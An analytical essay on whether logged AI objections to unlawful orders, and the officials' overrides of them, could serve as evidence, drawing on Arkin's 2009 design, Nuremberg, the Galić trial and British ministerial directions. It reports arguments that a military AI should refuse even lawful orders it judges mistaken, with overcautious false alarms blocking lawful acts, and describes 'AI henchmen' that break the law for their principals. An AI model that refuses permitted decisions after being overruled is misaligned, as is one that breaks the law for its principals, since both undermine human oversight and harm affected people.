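# Recorded AI objections as evidence in later prosecutions and inquiries

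## What a recorded AI objection is and where the idea comes from

Designers can build a government AI system to check instructions against the law before carrying them out. When an instruction looks unlawful, the system can refuse, or it can object and leave the decision to an official. If the official goes ahead, the system can record the request, the objection and who overruled it. This record might help a court or a public inquiry establish, perhaps years later, what the official knew at the time. It might also make officials more careful, because they would know about the record when they gave the order. Roboticists worked out a version of this idea for armed robots in 2009.

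### One order, from instruction to record

In an invented case, a colonel in a regional headquarters instructs her staff's air-strike planning system at 02:10 to add the building at the north end of a bridge to that night's targets. The system matches the coordinates to a clinic on the military's list of protected sites and finds no sign that anyone has warned the people inside. It replies that the strike appears unlawful, because the law of war protects medical buildings and, even where enemy fighters misuse one, the attacker normally has to give a warning first. The system will add the target only if an officer with the authority to overrule it does so under her own name. At 02:14 the colonel enters her credentials and a line of explanation: "Clinic empty since Tuesday, proceed." An aircraft bombs the building at 03:40.

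The system's message is a recorded objection: a statement that an AI system makes and stores before an act, explaining why the instruction appears unlawful or wrongful. The colonel's decision to proceed despite it is an override. The objection, the override, her name and the time, kept together, make up an override record. To be useful later, the record needs at least five things.

| Part of the record | In the colonel's case | Why a later reader needs it |
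|---|---|---|
| The exact instruction | The words she typed, with the coordinates | A summary could make the order look milder or worse than it was |
| The objection and its reasons | Protected site, no warning found | A bare "objection" could concern a war crime or a missing form |
| The model version | Which model, which release | Experts can then test how often that model objects without cause |
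| The name and authority of the person overriding | The colonel, and the rule that lets her approve targets | It fixes who decided, and whether she had the power to |
| The time of each step | 02:10, 02:14, 03:40 | It puts the warning before the act |

Her line about the empty clinic also belongs in the file, because it is the only record of why she thought the system was wrong.

An episode from the spring of 2026 suggests that the model version matters to more than engineers. During the war with Iran, an American analyst fed intelligence about a Chinese ship into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship before officials looked at the underlying material. The Indian Express, in *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* (2026), relates this from CNN's reporting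 and adds that CNN could not determine whether the tool was a commercial chatbot or an internal government system. Without that information, a court could not judge how much weight to give the machine's statement.

Custody covers who holds the record and who can alter, delete, classify or release it. If the colonel's own headquarters has custody, the record may be gone before anyone outside asks for it.

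Three kinds of body might ask for the record. A criminal court decides whether a particular person is guilty, and for serious crimes that usually depends in part on what the person knew. The record would be evidence of notice, which in law means that someone told a person something, whether or not it was true. The colonel had notice that the building was a clinic even if the clinic was empty. The record could also matter to the cases of others in the chain of command. The pilot might plead superior orders, the defence that he was carrying out a command. The general above the colonel might face command responsibility, which is a superior's criminal liability for subordinates' crimes that the superior knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. Whether the system had sent the general a copy of the override would then matter a good deal. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated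 War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) starts from the opposite problem, an AI tool that leads people into a targeting mistake, and names programmers, procurement officers, operators, battlefield commanders and superiors as candidates for blame. A recorded warning shortens that list, though probably not to one person.

A civil or administrative court decides whether the state or an official owes someone compensation, or whether a government decision can stand. In the United States, a person can sue a state official for damages under a statute known as Section 1983, and a court can set aside agency action that is arbitrary or contrary to law. Proof that an official ignored a warning might help a claimant in either type of case, but it would not remove the immunities and indemnities that, according to *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), often shield officials, especially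 federal ones.

A public inquiry establishes what happened and recommends changes, but it normally doesn't convict anyone or award compensation. Besides the colonel's file, the people running it would therefore want to know how often her headquarters overrode the system's objections and how often officers dropped a target because of them.

### The responsibility advisor of 2009

Most of these elements appear in a design from the Georgia Institute of Technology, where Ronald Arkin led a robotics laboratory. The US Army Research Office funded the project with a three-year grant of $300,000. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan wrote *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009) in reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow. He had argued that using fully autonomous weapons is unethical because somebody must be responsible for a possible war crime, and nobody could fairly be held responsible for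 one committed with such weapons. They proposed software called the responsibility advisor, which would make people explicitly accept responsibility at every step.

The robot in this design has two sets of constraints. Forbidding constraints come mainly from the laws of war and rule out, for example, firing on targets near cultural property. Obligating constraints come from the mission's rules of engagement and specify what the robot must attack. The robot may fire only if at least one constraint obliges it to and none forbids it. A module called the ethical governor applies the constraints and sets a variable, permission-to-fire, to true or false.

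Before a mission the advisor checks the operator's identity and date of training, then displays the mission's obligations one at a time, along with any prohibitions that have changed since the training. The operator accepts each one and finally types his or her name to take responsibility for the mission. The override comes later, if the governor has set permission-to-fire to false and the operator wants to shoot anyway. It goes as follows:

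1. The screen shows every constraint that firing would violate, with a written explanation, any expert opinion on similar cases and, if the operator asks for it, the relevant law of war.
2. The operator acknowledges each violation separately and ticks it off.
3. Two people authorise the override with codes, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. Their messages have to be independent of each other, arrive in the right order and come from outside the robot's own launching platform.
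4. The system logs the override and immediately sends a message about it to lawyers in the US military and to "International Authorities", whom the paper does not name.

An operator can also override the governor to stop a robot that is about to fire. One person can do this without entering codes or reading an explanation first. The override works as an exclusive-or, so it reverses the governor's output, whether that is to fire or to hold fire.

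| Governor's setting | Operator overrides? | Final permission-to-fire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | False | The robot holds fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | True | The robot can fire against the ethical recommendation |
| Fire | No | True | The robot has an obligation to fire |
| Fire | Yes | False | The operator has cancelled the robot's permission |

The second row describes the colonel's case. Arkin and colleagues held that at this point the machine stops being an autonomous robot and becomes an extension of the soldier, so the people who authorised the override must accept all responsibility for what follows.

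They claimed two benefits. One was a trail back to the responsible parties, based on the political theorist Michael Walzer's principle that recognisable war crimes require recognisable criminals. The other was that operators would weigh the decision more carefully if they knew the authorities were about to be told of possibly illegal force. Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the message to military lawyers "hopefully would discourage" soldiers from illegal engagements.

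The same paper generally advises against overriding a prohibition and says it may be wise to omit the feature altogether. Operators then could not use an override to violate the laws of war, and the system could err only by holding fire. This advice is in some tension with the second claimed benefit, because designers who were confident that the log and the message would deter unlawful orders would have had less reason to consider removing the override.

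They had no evidence either way. The working prototype covered only the steps before a mission. In the feasibility test, an experimenter playing a newcomer to the system ran two scenarios modelled on real events, and the advisor displayed the right rules, including the ban on firing at Taliban fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. The test included no overrides. Experiments on whether the advisor changed users' decisions were still going on when the paper appeared. Arkin told the magazine that "you never really know" whether the Defense Department would ever use the design.

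### From written rules to language models

The 2009 design is best read as history, because its objections differ in kind from those a present-day system would produce. Arkin's constraints were explicit rules written by people, and whoever wrote a constraint had to take responsibility for it. Arkin and colleagues deliberately kept opaque machine learning out of the ethical components so that an operator could inspect what the robot was basing its decisions on. When that system objected, an investigator could find the rule that triggered the objection and the person who had taken responsibility for it.

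A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, writes each objection from scratch. It can read a statute in ordinary language and apply it to an instruction that no programmer foresaw, whereas a list of rules covers only the cases its writers anticipated. But no one can trace the model's objection to a specific rule. The same model may also answer differently if the official rewords the question, and the reasons it gives are not necessarily the ones that produced the answer.

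The worth of an objection depends on two rates. The false alarm rate is the share of lawful instructions to which the AI objects, and the miss rate is the share of unlawful instructions to which it does not. General tests of legal skill give only a rough idea of either. *Law-Following AI* cites a benchmark on which GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, while language models recalled the right rule in only 59.2 per cent of cases. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so those figures are a poor guide to current systems. They also don't measure how a model responds to instructions from an impatient superior.

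### Refusal instead of a record

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, the lawyers Grimal and Pollard (2021) argued that a future military AI should refuse unlawful orders, and also lawful ones when it detects human error behind them. They tested the idea on the hardest case they could find, an order to launch nuclear weapons. They argued that commanders would have to use such systems as part of their legal duty to take precautions, and would have to respect a refusal rather than override it.

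The fullest version of the argument comes from O'Keefe and colleagues, who write about government in general. They want AI agents (systems that act on a computer as a human worker would) to be "law-following", meaning loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They worry about the "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves the people it works for and it expects to get away with it. At present, an official who wants something illegal done needs other people to do it, and they may refuse, partly because they fear punishment. AI henchmen would not have that fear, and they might also have erasable memory, which would leave investigators with less evidence than human accomplices do.

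These authors consider punishment after the event a weak safeguard in government because immunity and indemnity protect too many officials. They would rather have the state test whether a system obeys the law before putting it to work. That is a real difficulty for the override record, which has no effect unless somebody is later able and willing to hold the official to account. The colonel could not have used a law-following system to drop the bombs, and no one would need to prove what she knew.

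A system that refuses unlawful orders can also make mistakes. If the clinic had become an ammunition store, and somebody had given the warning by a loudspeaker that left no entry in the database, the system would block a lawful attack. *Law-Following AI* concedes part of this, since it does not call for obedience to every law and would let an agent take some legal risk. It also leaves open whether Congress could constitutionally require AI in the executive branch to refuse an interpretation of the law that the President has adopted. Any government that gives a human official the final decision, whether on that constitutional ground or simply because models make mistakes, will end up with some form of override and must then choose whether to record it. A government could also combine the two approaches by having AI refuse outright to take part in the gravest crimes and allowing a recorded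 override for the rest.

### The GenAI.mil exchange

Something resembling a recorded objection became public in December 2025. On 9 December the US War Department (2025), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched GenAI.mil, a chatbot platform for its staff that first ran a version of Google's Gemini. Wilkins reports in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal* that within minutes someone asked the chatbot to imagine a commander who orders a missile strike on a suspected drug boat, then a second missile to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The scenario closely followed the US military's second strike on a boat in September 2025. The chatbot replied that killing the survivors would be "an unambiguously illegal order that a service member would be required to disobey".

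The evidence for this exchange is a screenshot that an anonymous user posted on Reddit. The news site Straight Arrow News then found one unnamed military source with access to the platform who reported a similar answer. Even if the screenshot is genuine, the question was hypothetical, no official gave the chatbot an order, and nobody overrode its answer. The question also described the facts so plainly that the answer was hardly in doubt. A real instruction might give coordinates and a time without mentioning the survivors.

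If the exchange happened, it shows that a model in government service can produce an objection of the right form even though nobody has built a responsibility advisor. The department has said that more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war* (2026). If ten million of those prompts were lawful instructions, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would put ten thousand baseless objections on file. The platform now offers ChatGPT and Grok alongside Gemini (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*), so the file would have to identify which model had objected.

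### The nearest thing to a court case

No prosecution or public inquiry appears to have used a recorded AI objection so far, though a closed proceeding could have done so without publicity. The nearest case is a commercial one, Fortis Advisors v. Krafton, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in March 2026. Krafton, a video-game company, had bought a smaller studio and promised its former owners up to $250 million more if sales went well. When strong sales looked likely, Krafton's chief executive asked ChatGPT how to avoid the payment. Fortune (2026) reports that the chatbot first told him the payment would be "difficult to cancel", but helped him after he persisted. The court's opinion describes him as seeking a corporate "takeover" strategy. *How a Chatbot Broke Up a Corporate Marriage*, by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, notes that his exchanges with the chatbot became trial exhibits.

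A judge has therefore already treated a chatbot's discouraging answer as part of the account of what a decision-maker did next. The parallel is limited because Krafton is a private company, and the chatbot warned of difficulty, not illegality, then helped without asking anyone to put their name to an override. Someone at the company had also warned the chief executive before the chatbot did, so it is hard to say how much the chatbot's answer added. *Fortune* reports that Krafton's head of corporate development told him that dismissing the studio's leaders for cause would not cancel the debt and would invite a lawsuit. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, attributes the warning to the company's legal team.

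Two arguments favour override records for officials, and two count against them:

- An override record would give prosecutors what written orders and protests gave them after the Second World War, when Field Marshal Keitel's note on a memorandum of protest from Admiral Canaris helped to show at Nuremberg that he had read the warning and gone ahead.
- Some civil services already make a named person take formal responsibility for overruling advice, and the same rule for AI objections would make officials hesitate and leave no doubt afterwards about who had decided.
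- Officials who expect a record will respond with displacement, which means moving the decision to a channel that leaves no record instead of changing the decision.
- Even a complete record may help the defence, if the system objected so often that ignoring it was reasonable, or may expose the wrong person, if the name on the override belongs to a junior officer who was passing on someone else's order.

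## Written orders and written protests at war-crimes trials

After the Second World War, Allied prosecutors convicted senior German officers largely from the officers' own papers. Most of these were orders, but a few recorded protests against orders, and one protest includes the reply of the man who overruled it. That document is probably the closest precedent for an override record, so the argument that such records would help convict officials starts with it.

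### The Canaris memorandum

On 8 September 1941, eleven weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union, General Hermann Reinecke signed regulations for the treatment of Soviet prisoners of war. Reinecke served in the OKW, the high command of the German armed forces, whose chief was Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel. The regulations described Bolshevism as the deadly enemy of National Socialist Germany and provided for picking out prisoners whose politics made them seem dangerous. A week later Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of military intelligence, objected to the regulations in writing.

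Canaris conceded at the start that the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war did not bind Germany in its dealings with the Soviet Union. But he wrote that general international law still applied, and that since the eighteenth century it had come to treat captivity as "neither revenge nor punishment, but solely protective custody". The history website PHDN reproduces the page of the Nuremberg judgment that quotes him. He also wrote that under international law the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, should have nothing to do with the matter.

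Keitel initialled a handwritten reply on the memorandum and dated it 23 September. He attributed the objections to "the military concept of chivalrous warfare". He wrote that this war was "the destruction of an ideology" and concluded, "Therefore I approve and back the measures."

The file that later reached the court contained the regulations, the objection and the reasons for it, and the handwriting of the man who let the order stand. The colonel's file would need the same things, a model version, and little else.

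The judges of the International Military Tribunal, which the four main Allied powers set up at Nuremberg to try the surviving German leaders, used the memorandum twice. The defence had argued that Germany owed Soviet prisoners nothing under the Geneva Convention because the Soviet Union was not a party to it. The judges replied that Canaris had "correctly stated the legal position" and that his superiors had ignored him. The memorandum served as proof that a German officer had known the law in 1941 and told his superiors what it was. The judges also used it against Keitel himself.

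### What the note did to Keitel's defence

On 5 April 1946 Keitel's lawyer, Otto Nelte, handed him the file in court and asked him to explain it. According to the transcript on the website TracesOfWar, Keitel said that he had studied the report, shared Canaris's objections, and taken all the papers to Hitler to ask him to cancel the provisions. He said that Hitler refused "point-blank", so he sent the file back to Canaris with his marginal notes, and the order stayed in force. Keitel added that the prisoners had been treated much better in practice than the instructions suggested, but about three million Soviet prisoners died in German hands.

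Nothing in the note supports the story about Hitler, though the story may be true. Keitel wrote in the first person, did not mention Hitler, and gave his own reason for rejecting the objection. In testimony published by the Nuremberg Trials Project, an archive at Harvard Law School, he described putting a disagreement on another question into a handwritten memorandum for Hitler, because nobody ever got past the second sentence in conversation with him. He did not claim to have written anything similar about the Soviet prisoners.

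Keitel's claim that he had shared the legal objection also damaged him if the judges believed it, because he could no longer say he had thought the measures were lawful. That left him arguing that he had no choice. His lawyer told the court that soldiers live under a principle of "absolute obedience" contained in their oath (the speech is in the trial record at Project Gutenberg). Article 8 of the Tribunal's charter had already ruled out superior orders as a defence and allowed them only as a reason to reduce his sentence.

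The judges mentioned Keitel's account of arguing with Hitler in one sentence of their judgment and did not say whether they believed it. They found nothing in mitigation because, in the text reproduced by TracesOfWar, he had committed the crimes "consciously, ruthlessly and without military excuse or justification". They convicted him on all four counts, and the Allies hanged him in October 1946.

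The same judgment cites a second paper with Keitel's writing on it. Keitel had suggested holding workmen's relatives responsible for sabotage. Josef Terboven, who governed occupied Norway, wrote to Hitler that this could work only if firing squads were allowed. Keitel wrote on the memorandum: "Yes, that is the best." Terboven was asking for harsher measures, not protesting, but his letter set out what the policy would mean, and Keitel's comment shows that he understood this.

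Keitel could dispute spoken warnings and orders more easily than written ones. Erwin Lahousen, one of Canaris's officers, testified that in September 1939, aboard Hitler's train, Keitel had told him that the Polish intelligentsia, nobility and Jews were to be killed. Keitel did not remember the conversation, but he admitted that the policy existed, according to PHDN's copy of the judgment. The Nuremberg Trials Project records that Lahousen said he "could of course be wrong" in his recollection of another subject.

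A spoken protest could still serve as evidence. In 1944 the Germans shot fifty Royal Air Force officers who had escaped from the camp at Sagan, and General von Grävenitz objected to Keitel that the Convention did not treat escape as a dishonourable offence. Keitel agreed under cross-examination that Grävenitz had said this. He then described another general's account of the meeting as "a reminiscence which goes back over several years" (TracesOfWar, *Hearing Wilhelm Keitel 5*), an objection he could not make to his own handwriting.

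### Why the prosecutors preferred paper

Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, promised in his opening speech that he would not ask the judges to convict anyone on the word of the defendants' enemies, because the Germans' own books and records could prove every count. Defence lawyers could accuse a survivor of bias or a former colleague of trying to save himself, but neither attack works well against an order the defendant signed years before he had reason to expect a trial.

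Documents also changed what was in dispute. The Soviet prosecutor, General Rudenko, asked Keitel whether he had signed a directive of 13 May 1941 that let German officers have suspect civilians shot without trial. Keitel replied that he had never denied it, but had explained how the document came about and who was behind it (Nuremberg Trials Project). By the end, the judges observed, he no longer denied his connection with the acts in the documents and could only try to excuse them.

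A document can settle several facts, and the Canaris file is useful because it happens to settle four.

The note shows that Keitel made the decision, although Reinecke had signed the regulations. Keitel told the court that his duties at Hitler's headquarters kept him from continuous contact with his offices, that three departments did the routine work on prisoners, and that he became involved only when a decision was needed. Without the note, he could have claimed that the regulations were decided one level below him. He tried something similar with another exhibit, an order in the OKW's name to hand recaptured prisoners to the police. It bore a police chief's signature, and Keitel said that he had never seen it and could not explain it.

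His note shows that he knew of the objection and its reasons, because he wrote it on the page that contains them. It also shows that he knew by 23 September at the latest. Everything the regulations caused from then on happened with his knowledge, although a careful defence lawyer could still have argued about the previous fifteen days.

The fourth fact, that the accused understood the warning, is the hardest to establish from most files. An accused person may have misread a warning or thought that it concerned something minor. Keitel's note rules this out, and proves much more than a signature or a ticked box would have, because in it he answered Canaris's argument. He understood that Canaris was appealing to the customs of war, and he replied that those customs did not apply to this enemy.

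The defence also found weaknesses in captured documents at the later trial of fourteen senior officers, known as the High Command case. The judgment, the American Military Tribunal's *United States of America vs. Wilhelm von Leeb, et al* (1948), counts 1,778 prosecution documents, most of them from captured German records. The defendants complained that the prosecution had taken papers out of context and that other papers would explain them. The judges had 1,503 folders shipped from Washington, and the defence copied 2,058 pages from them to use as exhibits. One lawyer also claimed to have found 1,936 translation mistakes in about half of the prosecution's document books. When the judges asked for lists, the defence named only a few dozen documents, and the prosecution accepted nearly all the corrections.

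If the prosecution in a case about an AI record showed the court one objection, the defence would probably make the same request, asking for every objection the system had made that year.

### The generals who passed orders on

Most of the fourteen defendants in the High Command case had received the criminal orders from superiors rather than devising them, so the judges had to decide what the law required of an officer who received such an order. The statute for these trials provided that a superior's order did not free anyone from responsibility, though it might reduce the punishment. The American Military Tribunal explained that any other rule would put all the guilt on Hitler, since he alone held supreme authority. It added that a state can act only through people, so a law that restrains states has to restrain the people who carry out their policies.

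The judges applied a narrower test to an officer who merely transmitted an order. They held him responsible if the order was criminal on its face, or if the prosecution showed that he had known it was criminal.

Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb commanded the northern group of armies in the invasion of the Soviet Union. The Commissar Order of June 1941 required German troops to kill captured Soviet political officers. Leeb protested to his superiors and did not pass the order on, though it reached his units by another route. The judges acquitted him on that charge and held his subordinates responsible for their own use of the order. But his headquarters did pass on the directive of 13 May 1941 about shooting civilians, which Keitel had signed. The judges convicted him for that and sentenced him to three years, which he had already served. Other generals, including Hermann Hoth, passed the Commissar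 Order to their troops and received much longer sentences.

Leeb and Keitel both claimed to have objected to their superiors. The judges gave Leeb credit because he then took no part in the order himself. Keitel, by his own account, objected and then endorsed the measures in writing. An official who overrides an AI system and later says that she had private doubts would be in Keitel's position.

The test for passing on an order also shows that a recorded objection would matter most when the order doesn't look criminal. Anyone can see without a warning that an order to shoot prisoners is criminal. But the colonel's instruction to add a building to a target list looks like any other, so a prosecutor would have to prove separately that she knew what was wrong with it.

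### The protests over Sarajevo

Half a century later, another court, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), mostly had to infer the orders of an accused commander, General Stanislav Galić. He led the Bosnian Serb corps that surrounded Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994. Prosecutors charged him with a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. He denied knowing of any such crimes, and his defence produced written orders in which he told his troops not to target civilians.

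In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the judges considered separately what Galić knew, beginning with the protests. United Nations officers had complained to him in person throughout the siege of Sarajevo. One of them, Bergeron, met him at least 25 times and each time went through the shelling, sniping and casualties since their last meeting. Fraser, also a UN officer, said the UN protested by letter and, more effectively, by asking for a meeting. When UN troops found physical evidence of a sniping incident, such as a civilian's body, they first sent Galić a written protest "to establish a record", according to the judgment.

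As with Keitel, Galić's replies proved more than the protests could have alone. He sometimes denied the incident, blamed the other side or promised to investigate, but at other times he was franker. According to Abdel-Razek, who commanded the UN forces in the city, Galić declared that he would keep stopping people from crossing the airport by any means. A military observer, Henneberry, testified that Galić had confirmed that the aim was to destroy the city or rid it of Muslims. The judges wrote that his responses formed "the backdrop of his knowledge" that his subordinates were committing crimes.

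The protests also helped to prove that Galić was in control. Fraser noticed that the sniping fell after meetings with him. Another observer, Hermer, complained about sniping to Galić's liaison officer, Major Inđić, who denied that his side was involved. Hermer then told him, falsely, that a CNN crew was at the scene. Inđić called back to say that the sniping had a legitimate reason but would stop, and it soon did. A commander whose headquarters can stop the firing after a complaint could probably have stopped it earlier. An AI log would provide similar evidence if it also recorded the cases where the official accepted the objection and dropped the target.

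Inđić testified for the defence that a protest had to give the time, place, direction of fire, weapon and consequences to be specific enough to act on, and that most did not. The judges answered that the failure to respond pointed to a deliberate intent to let the situation continue rather than any real difficulty in investigating it. They accepted that Galić might not have known of every crime. But they reasoned that any reasonable commander would have known from the number of complaints to look further, and that if Galić remained ignorant after that, it could only be because he had refused to find out.

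On appeal, Galić argued again that the protests were imprecise and often unfounded, and that his subordinates had never passed on to him the ones they received. The appeals judges rejected each argument in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2006). On the last, they relied on evidence that his corps had an efficient reporting system, from which the trial judges had inferred that the complaints reached him. The trial judges had concluded that he was "well aware of the unlawful activities of his troops" (UN News' *UN tribunal sentences Bosnian Serb general to 20 years' jail*) and sentenced him to 20 years. The appeals court dismissed all 19 of his grounds and raised the sentence to life imprisonment, the first time the tribunal had imposed a life sentence on appeal, according to IWPR's *Life Sentence for the Siege of Sarajevo*.

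The judges had two reasons besides the protests for finding that the commander knew of the attacks. First, his corps was using more ammunition than regular operations required, and a commander short of infantry would have watched his artillery closely. Second, the attacks were notorious and went on for 23 months, and his headquarters followed the press coverage. The judges also held that knowledge is easier to prove against a commander in a disciplined, formal chain of command. A government department with a logged AI system would presumably be at least as formal.

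Inđić said that 95 per cent of the protests from military observers and battalion liaison officers were spoken, and that nobody kept a record of the spoken ones. Without a record, those protests could be disputed years later. At Galić's trial Inđić testified that he had never received protests alleging such crimes (IWPR), although the judgment records that he later accepted that he had received about a hundred protests over sniper fire.

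Galić returned to The Hague in 2013 as a defence witness for Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb wartime president. He claimed he had never received a protest letter from UN military observers. When the prosecutor quoted officers who had protested to him face to face, he said he did not consider oral protests "official" (Detektor's *Galic Says that Sarajevo Was Not Deprived of Humanitarian Aid* (2013)). When the prosecutor put a series of protest letters to him, he said instead that he had checked the information with subordinate commands (Detektor's *Karadzic Civilian Victims in Sarajevo* (2013)).

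In defence evidence at Galić's trial, a retired Ukrainian colonel, Tsynchenko, who had been deputy commander of UN forces in the sector, testified that both sides fired and that both received official protests almost every day (Bogati (2003), in *Courtside*). One of Galić's officers said that many protests had no basis in fact. The judges still convicted Galić, so receiving many complaints does not automatically excuse ignoring them. But civilians were dying in Sarajevo, and UN officers could point to the bodies. An AI system with a high false alarm rate would have no comparable evidence for most of its objections.

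### How far the comparison holds

The two precedents differ from each other as well as from an AI record.

| | Canaris memorandum | UN protests to Galić | AI override record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who objected | A senior officer in the same command | Officers of an outside force | Software that the official's own government runs |
| When | While the order was in force | After attacks, over 23 months | Before the act |
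| The reply | Handwritten approval with a reason | Mostly spoken denials, threats and admissions | Whatever the system makes the official enter |
| Who could produce it later | The Allies, who had captured it | UN officers, from their own reports and memory | Usually the official's own department |
| The order itself | Written regulations, severe on their face | Largely a matter of inference | Often ordinary-looking |

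The AI record is stronger evidence than the UN protests in its timing, because the colonel's system objected to the particular strike 90 minutes before the bombing. Each UN protest concerned people who were already dead or wounded, so it gave Galić notice only of what his troops were likely to do next.

The objector's standing is a more difficult issue. An official can claim to have taken an AI system's objection for a malfunction, sometimes with good reason. Keitel could hardly have said that about a memorandum from Canaris, an admiral with access to legal advice. But the Nuremberg judges checked the law for themselves rather than relying on Canaris's rank, and found that he had it right. A court could do the same with an AI system's statement. The judges were also able to use the memorandum as evidence without testimony from Canaris, whom the SS had hanged in April 1945.

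The Nuremberg comparison is weakest on custody of the records. Germany had lost the war completely, and no German government remained to classify the files or refuse to hand them over. Even so, the archive had gaps. Nobody has found a written order from Hitler for the Holocaust, and on 27 July 1941 an instruction went out to destroy every copy of the May directive about shooting civilians, while keeping the directive in force. At least one copy survived, since Rudenko confronted Keitel with it. Officials in a government that has not collapsed would have more time and better lawyers to help them withhold or destroy records.

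Sarajevo is the better model on this point because the people who protested were outsiders who could testify about what they had said. An AI record would have the same advantage only if a copy were sent outside the department immediately, like the override message in Arkin's 2009 design.

Keitel's candour would also be hard to reproduce. He wrote "I approve and back the measures" in September 1941, when the German army was approaching Moscow and he had no reason to imagine a foreign judge reading it. An official who types an explanation into an override screen knows who might later read it, and she would probably write something that sounds better.

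The passage on Keitel's war crimes lists the Canaris memorandum among more than a dozen orders, directives and conversations, and the judges would almost certainly have convicted him without it. He had signed directives on hostages and on civilians, and he admitted in court that he had not believed Hitler's order to kill captured commandos was legal. In his case the protest mainly took away an excuse. The protests to Galić carried more weight because the court had less direct evidence of his orders. An AI objection seems likely to matter most in cases like his, where the instruction looks harmless and the accused denies having understood it.

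The colonel's case is of that kind, but in her reply she disputed a fact, writing that the clinic had been empty since Tuesday. As far as anyone can tell, she accepted the rule, which Keitel had rejected while accepting the facts. If she believed what she wrote, she can plead honest mistake, which Keitel could not, and the record is her best evidence for it. To convict her, the prosecution would need evidence from outside the override record, such as a surveillance report from Wednesday showing patients at the door, and proof that she had seen it.

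## Civil-service rules that make a named person own the override

Most instructions that a government AI system objects to will concern ordinary administration, such as a contract that breaks procurement rules or a benefit that an agency stopped paying without good evidence, rather than war crimes. Britain and Germany already have procedures for overruling an official who objects to such a decision, and in both countries someone senior has to take responsibility for going ahead. The best argument for override records in ordinary government is that designers could copy these procedures. In the Netherlands, by comparison, an official's correct warning about childcare benefits went unanswered in 2017 and did not reach parliament for more than three years.

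### The British ministerial direction

Each British government department has an accounting officer, normally its permanent secretary (the most senior civil servant). This official works for the minister but is also personally accountable to Parliament for how the department uses public money. If the minister wants to spend money in a way the accounting officer cannot defend, the minister must give a ministerial direction, a formal written order to go ahead anyway.

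The rules are in HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*. The Treasury issued a new edition in April 2026, but its description of the changes, which the tracking site govukdiff (2026) reproduces, does not mention directions. Under the 2025 text, the accounting officer applies four tests:

| Test | What the proposal needs |
|---|---|
| Regularity | A legal basis, Parliament's authority and room in the agreed budget |
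| Propriety | High standards of public conduct, and respect for Parliament's controls and expectations |
| Value for money | A better return for the public purse than the alternatives, including doing nothing |
| Feasibility | A realistic prospect of delivery on time with the resources available |

If a proposal fails one of them, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The accounting officer tells the minister and looks for a way to change the proposal so that it passes.
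2. If there is none and the minister still wants to proceed, the accounting officer asks for a direction and specifies which test the proposal fails. It is good practice to talk to the Treasury first.
3. The minister gives the direction in writing. If the minister gives it orally, someone must confirm it in writing promptly.
4. The accounting officer carries it out "without further ado".
5. The accounting officer promptly sends the request, the direction and any other relevant papers to four recipients outside the department. They are the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, the committee of MPs that covers the department, the head of the National Audit Office, and the Treasury Officer of Accounts.
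6. The accounting officer publishes the request and the direction on the government's website, unless the public interest requires secrecy. In that case the four recipients still get the papers, along with an estimate of when publication will be possible.

A direction establishes who decided, but it does not make the decision lawful. Improper spending remains improper after the minister has signed, and a court can still find it illegal. If circumstances change, the accounting officer also has to consider whether the direction still covers what the department is doing. An AI override would need a similar limit. Otherwise, the colonel's four words about the clinic could authorise a second strike a week later, when the patients were back.

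Civil Service World, a magazine for government staff, explained in 2012 that a direction protects a permanent secretary who later has to appear before a committee of MPs, so the official has a selfish reason to ask for one. The direction also puts the minister's name on a decision that the department's top official would not defend, which gives the minister a selfish reason to refuse or to drop the plan.

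### How often ministers sign

Ministerial directions are rare. *Civil Service World* counted 54 in the two decades before its 2012 article, including five in each of the election years 1992 and 2010. A government list, *Ministerial Directions*, covers later years, because departments have been expected to publish directions since 2011. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* gives the totals for 2018 to 2020.

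| Year | Directions |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 5 |
| 2010 | 5 |
| 2011 to 2014 | None published |
| 2015 and 2016 | At least one published each year |
| 2017 | None published |
| 2018 | 7 |
| 2019 | 5 |
| 2020 | 19 |
| 2021 to 2026 | At least one published each year |

Most of the 2020 directions concerned support for businesses during the pandemic. In June, the business secretary, Alok Sharma, overrode officials' doubts about value for money six times. Durrant (2021), of the Institute for Government think tank, thought this might be understandable in a crisis but should not become a habit. He also wrote that ministers who hear such concerns normally choose another option.

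If he is right, the low numbers are a sign of success, since the prospect of signing makes ministers think again. But the numbers would also be low if officials were afraid to ask for a direction. The public count also excludes any confidential directions. In February 2026 an MP asked whether ministers had issued any since July 2024, and the Treasury minister James Murray replied in March that the government does not publish that information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026). Overrides in defence and intelligence would probably be confidential more often than most.

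### The Pergau Dam

The best-known direction concerned a hydroelectric dam on the Pergau river in Malaysia. Sir Tim Lankester was the accounting officer of the Overseas Development Administration (ODA), which ran Britain's aid budget. He advised against paying for the dam because it was economically unsound. The South China Morning Post's *Ruling indicates judicial curbs on politics* (1994) quotes him calling it "a very bad buy". The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed him in 1991 to go ahead. Malaysia was buying large quantities of British arms at the time, and many people suspected that the aid was part of the deal.

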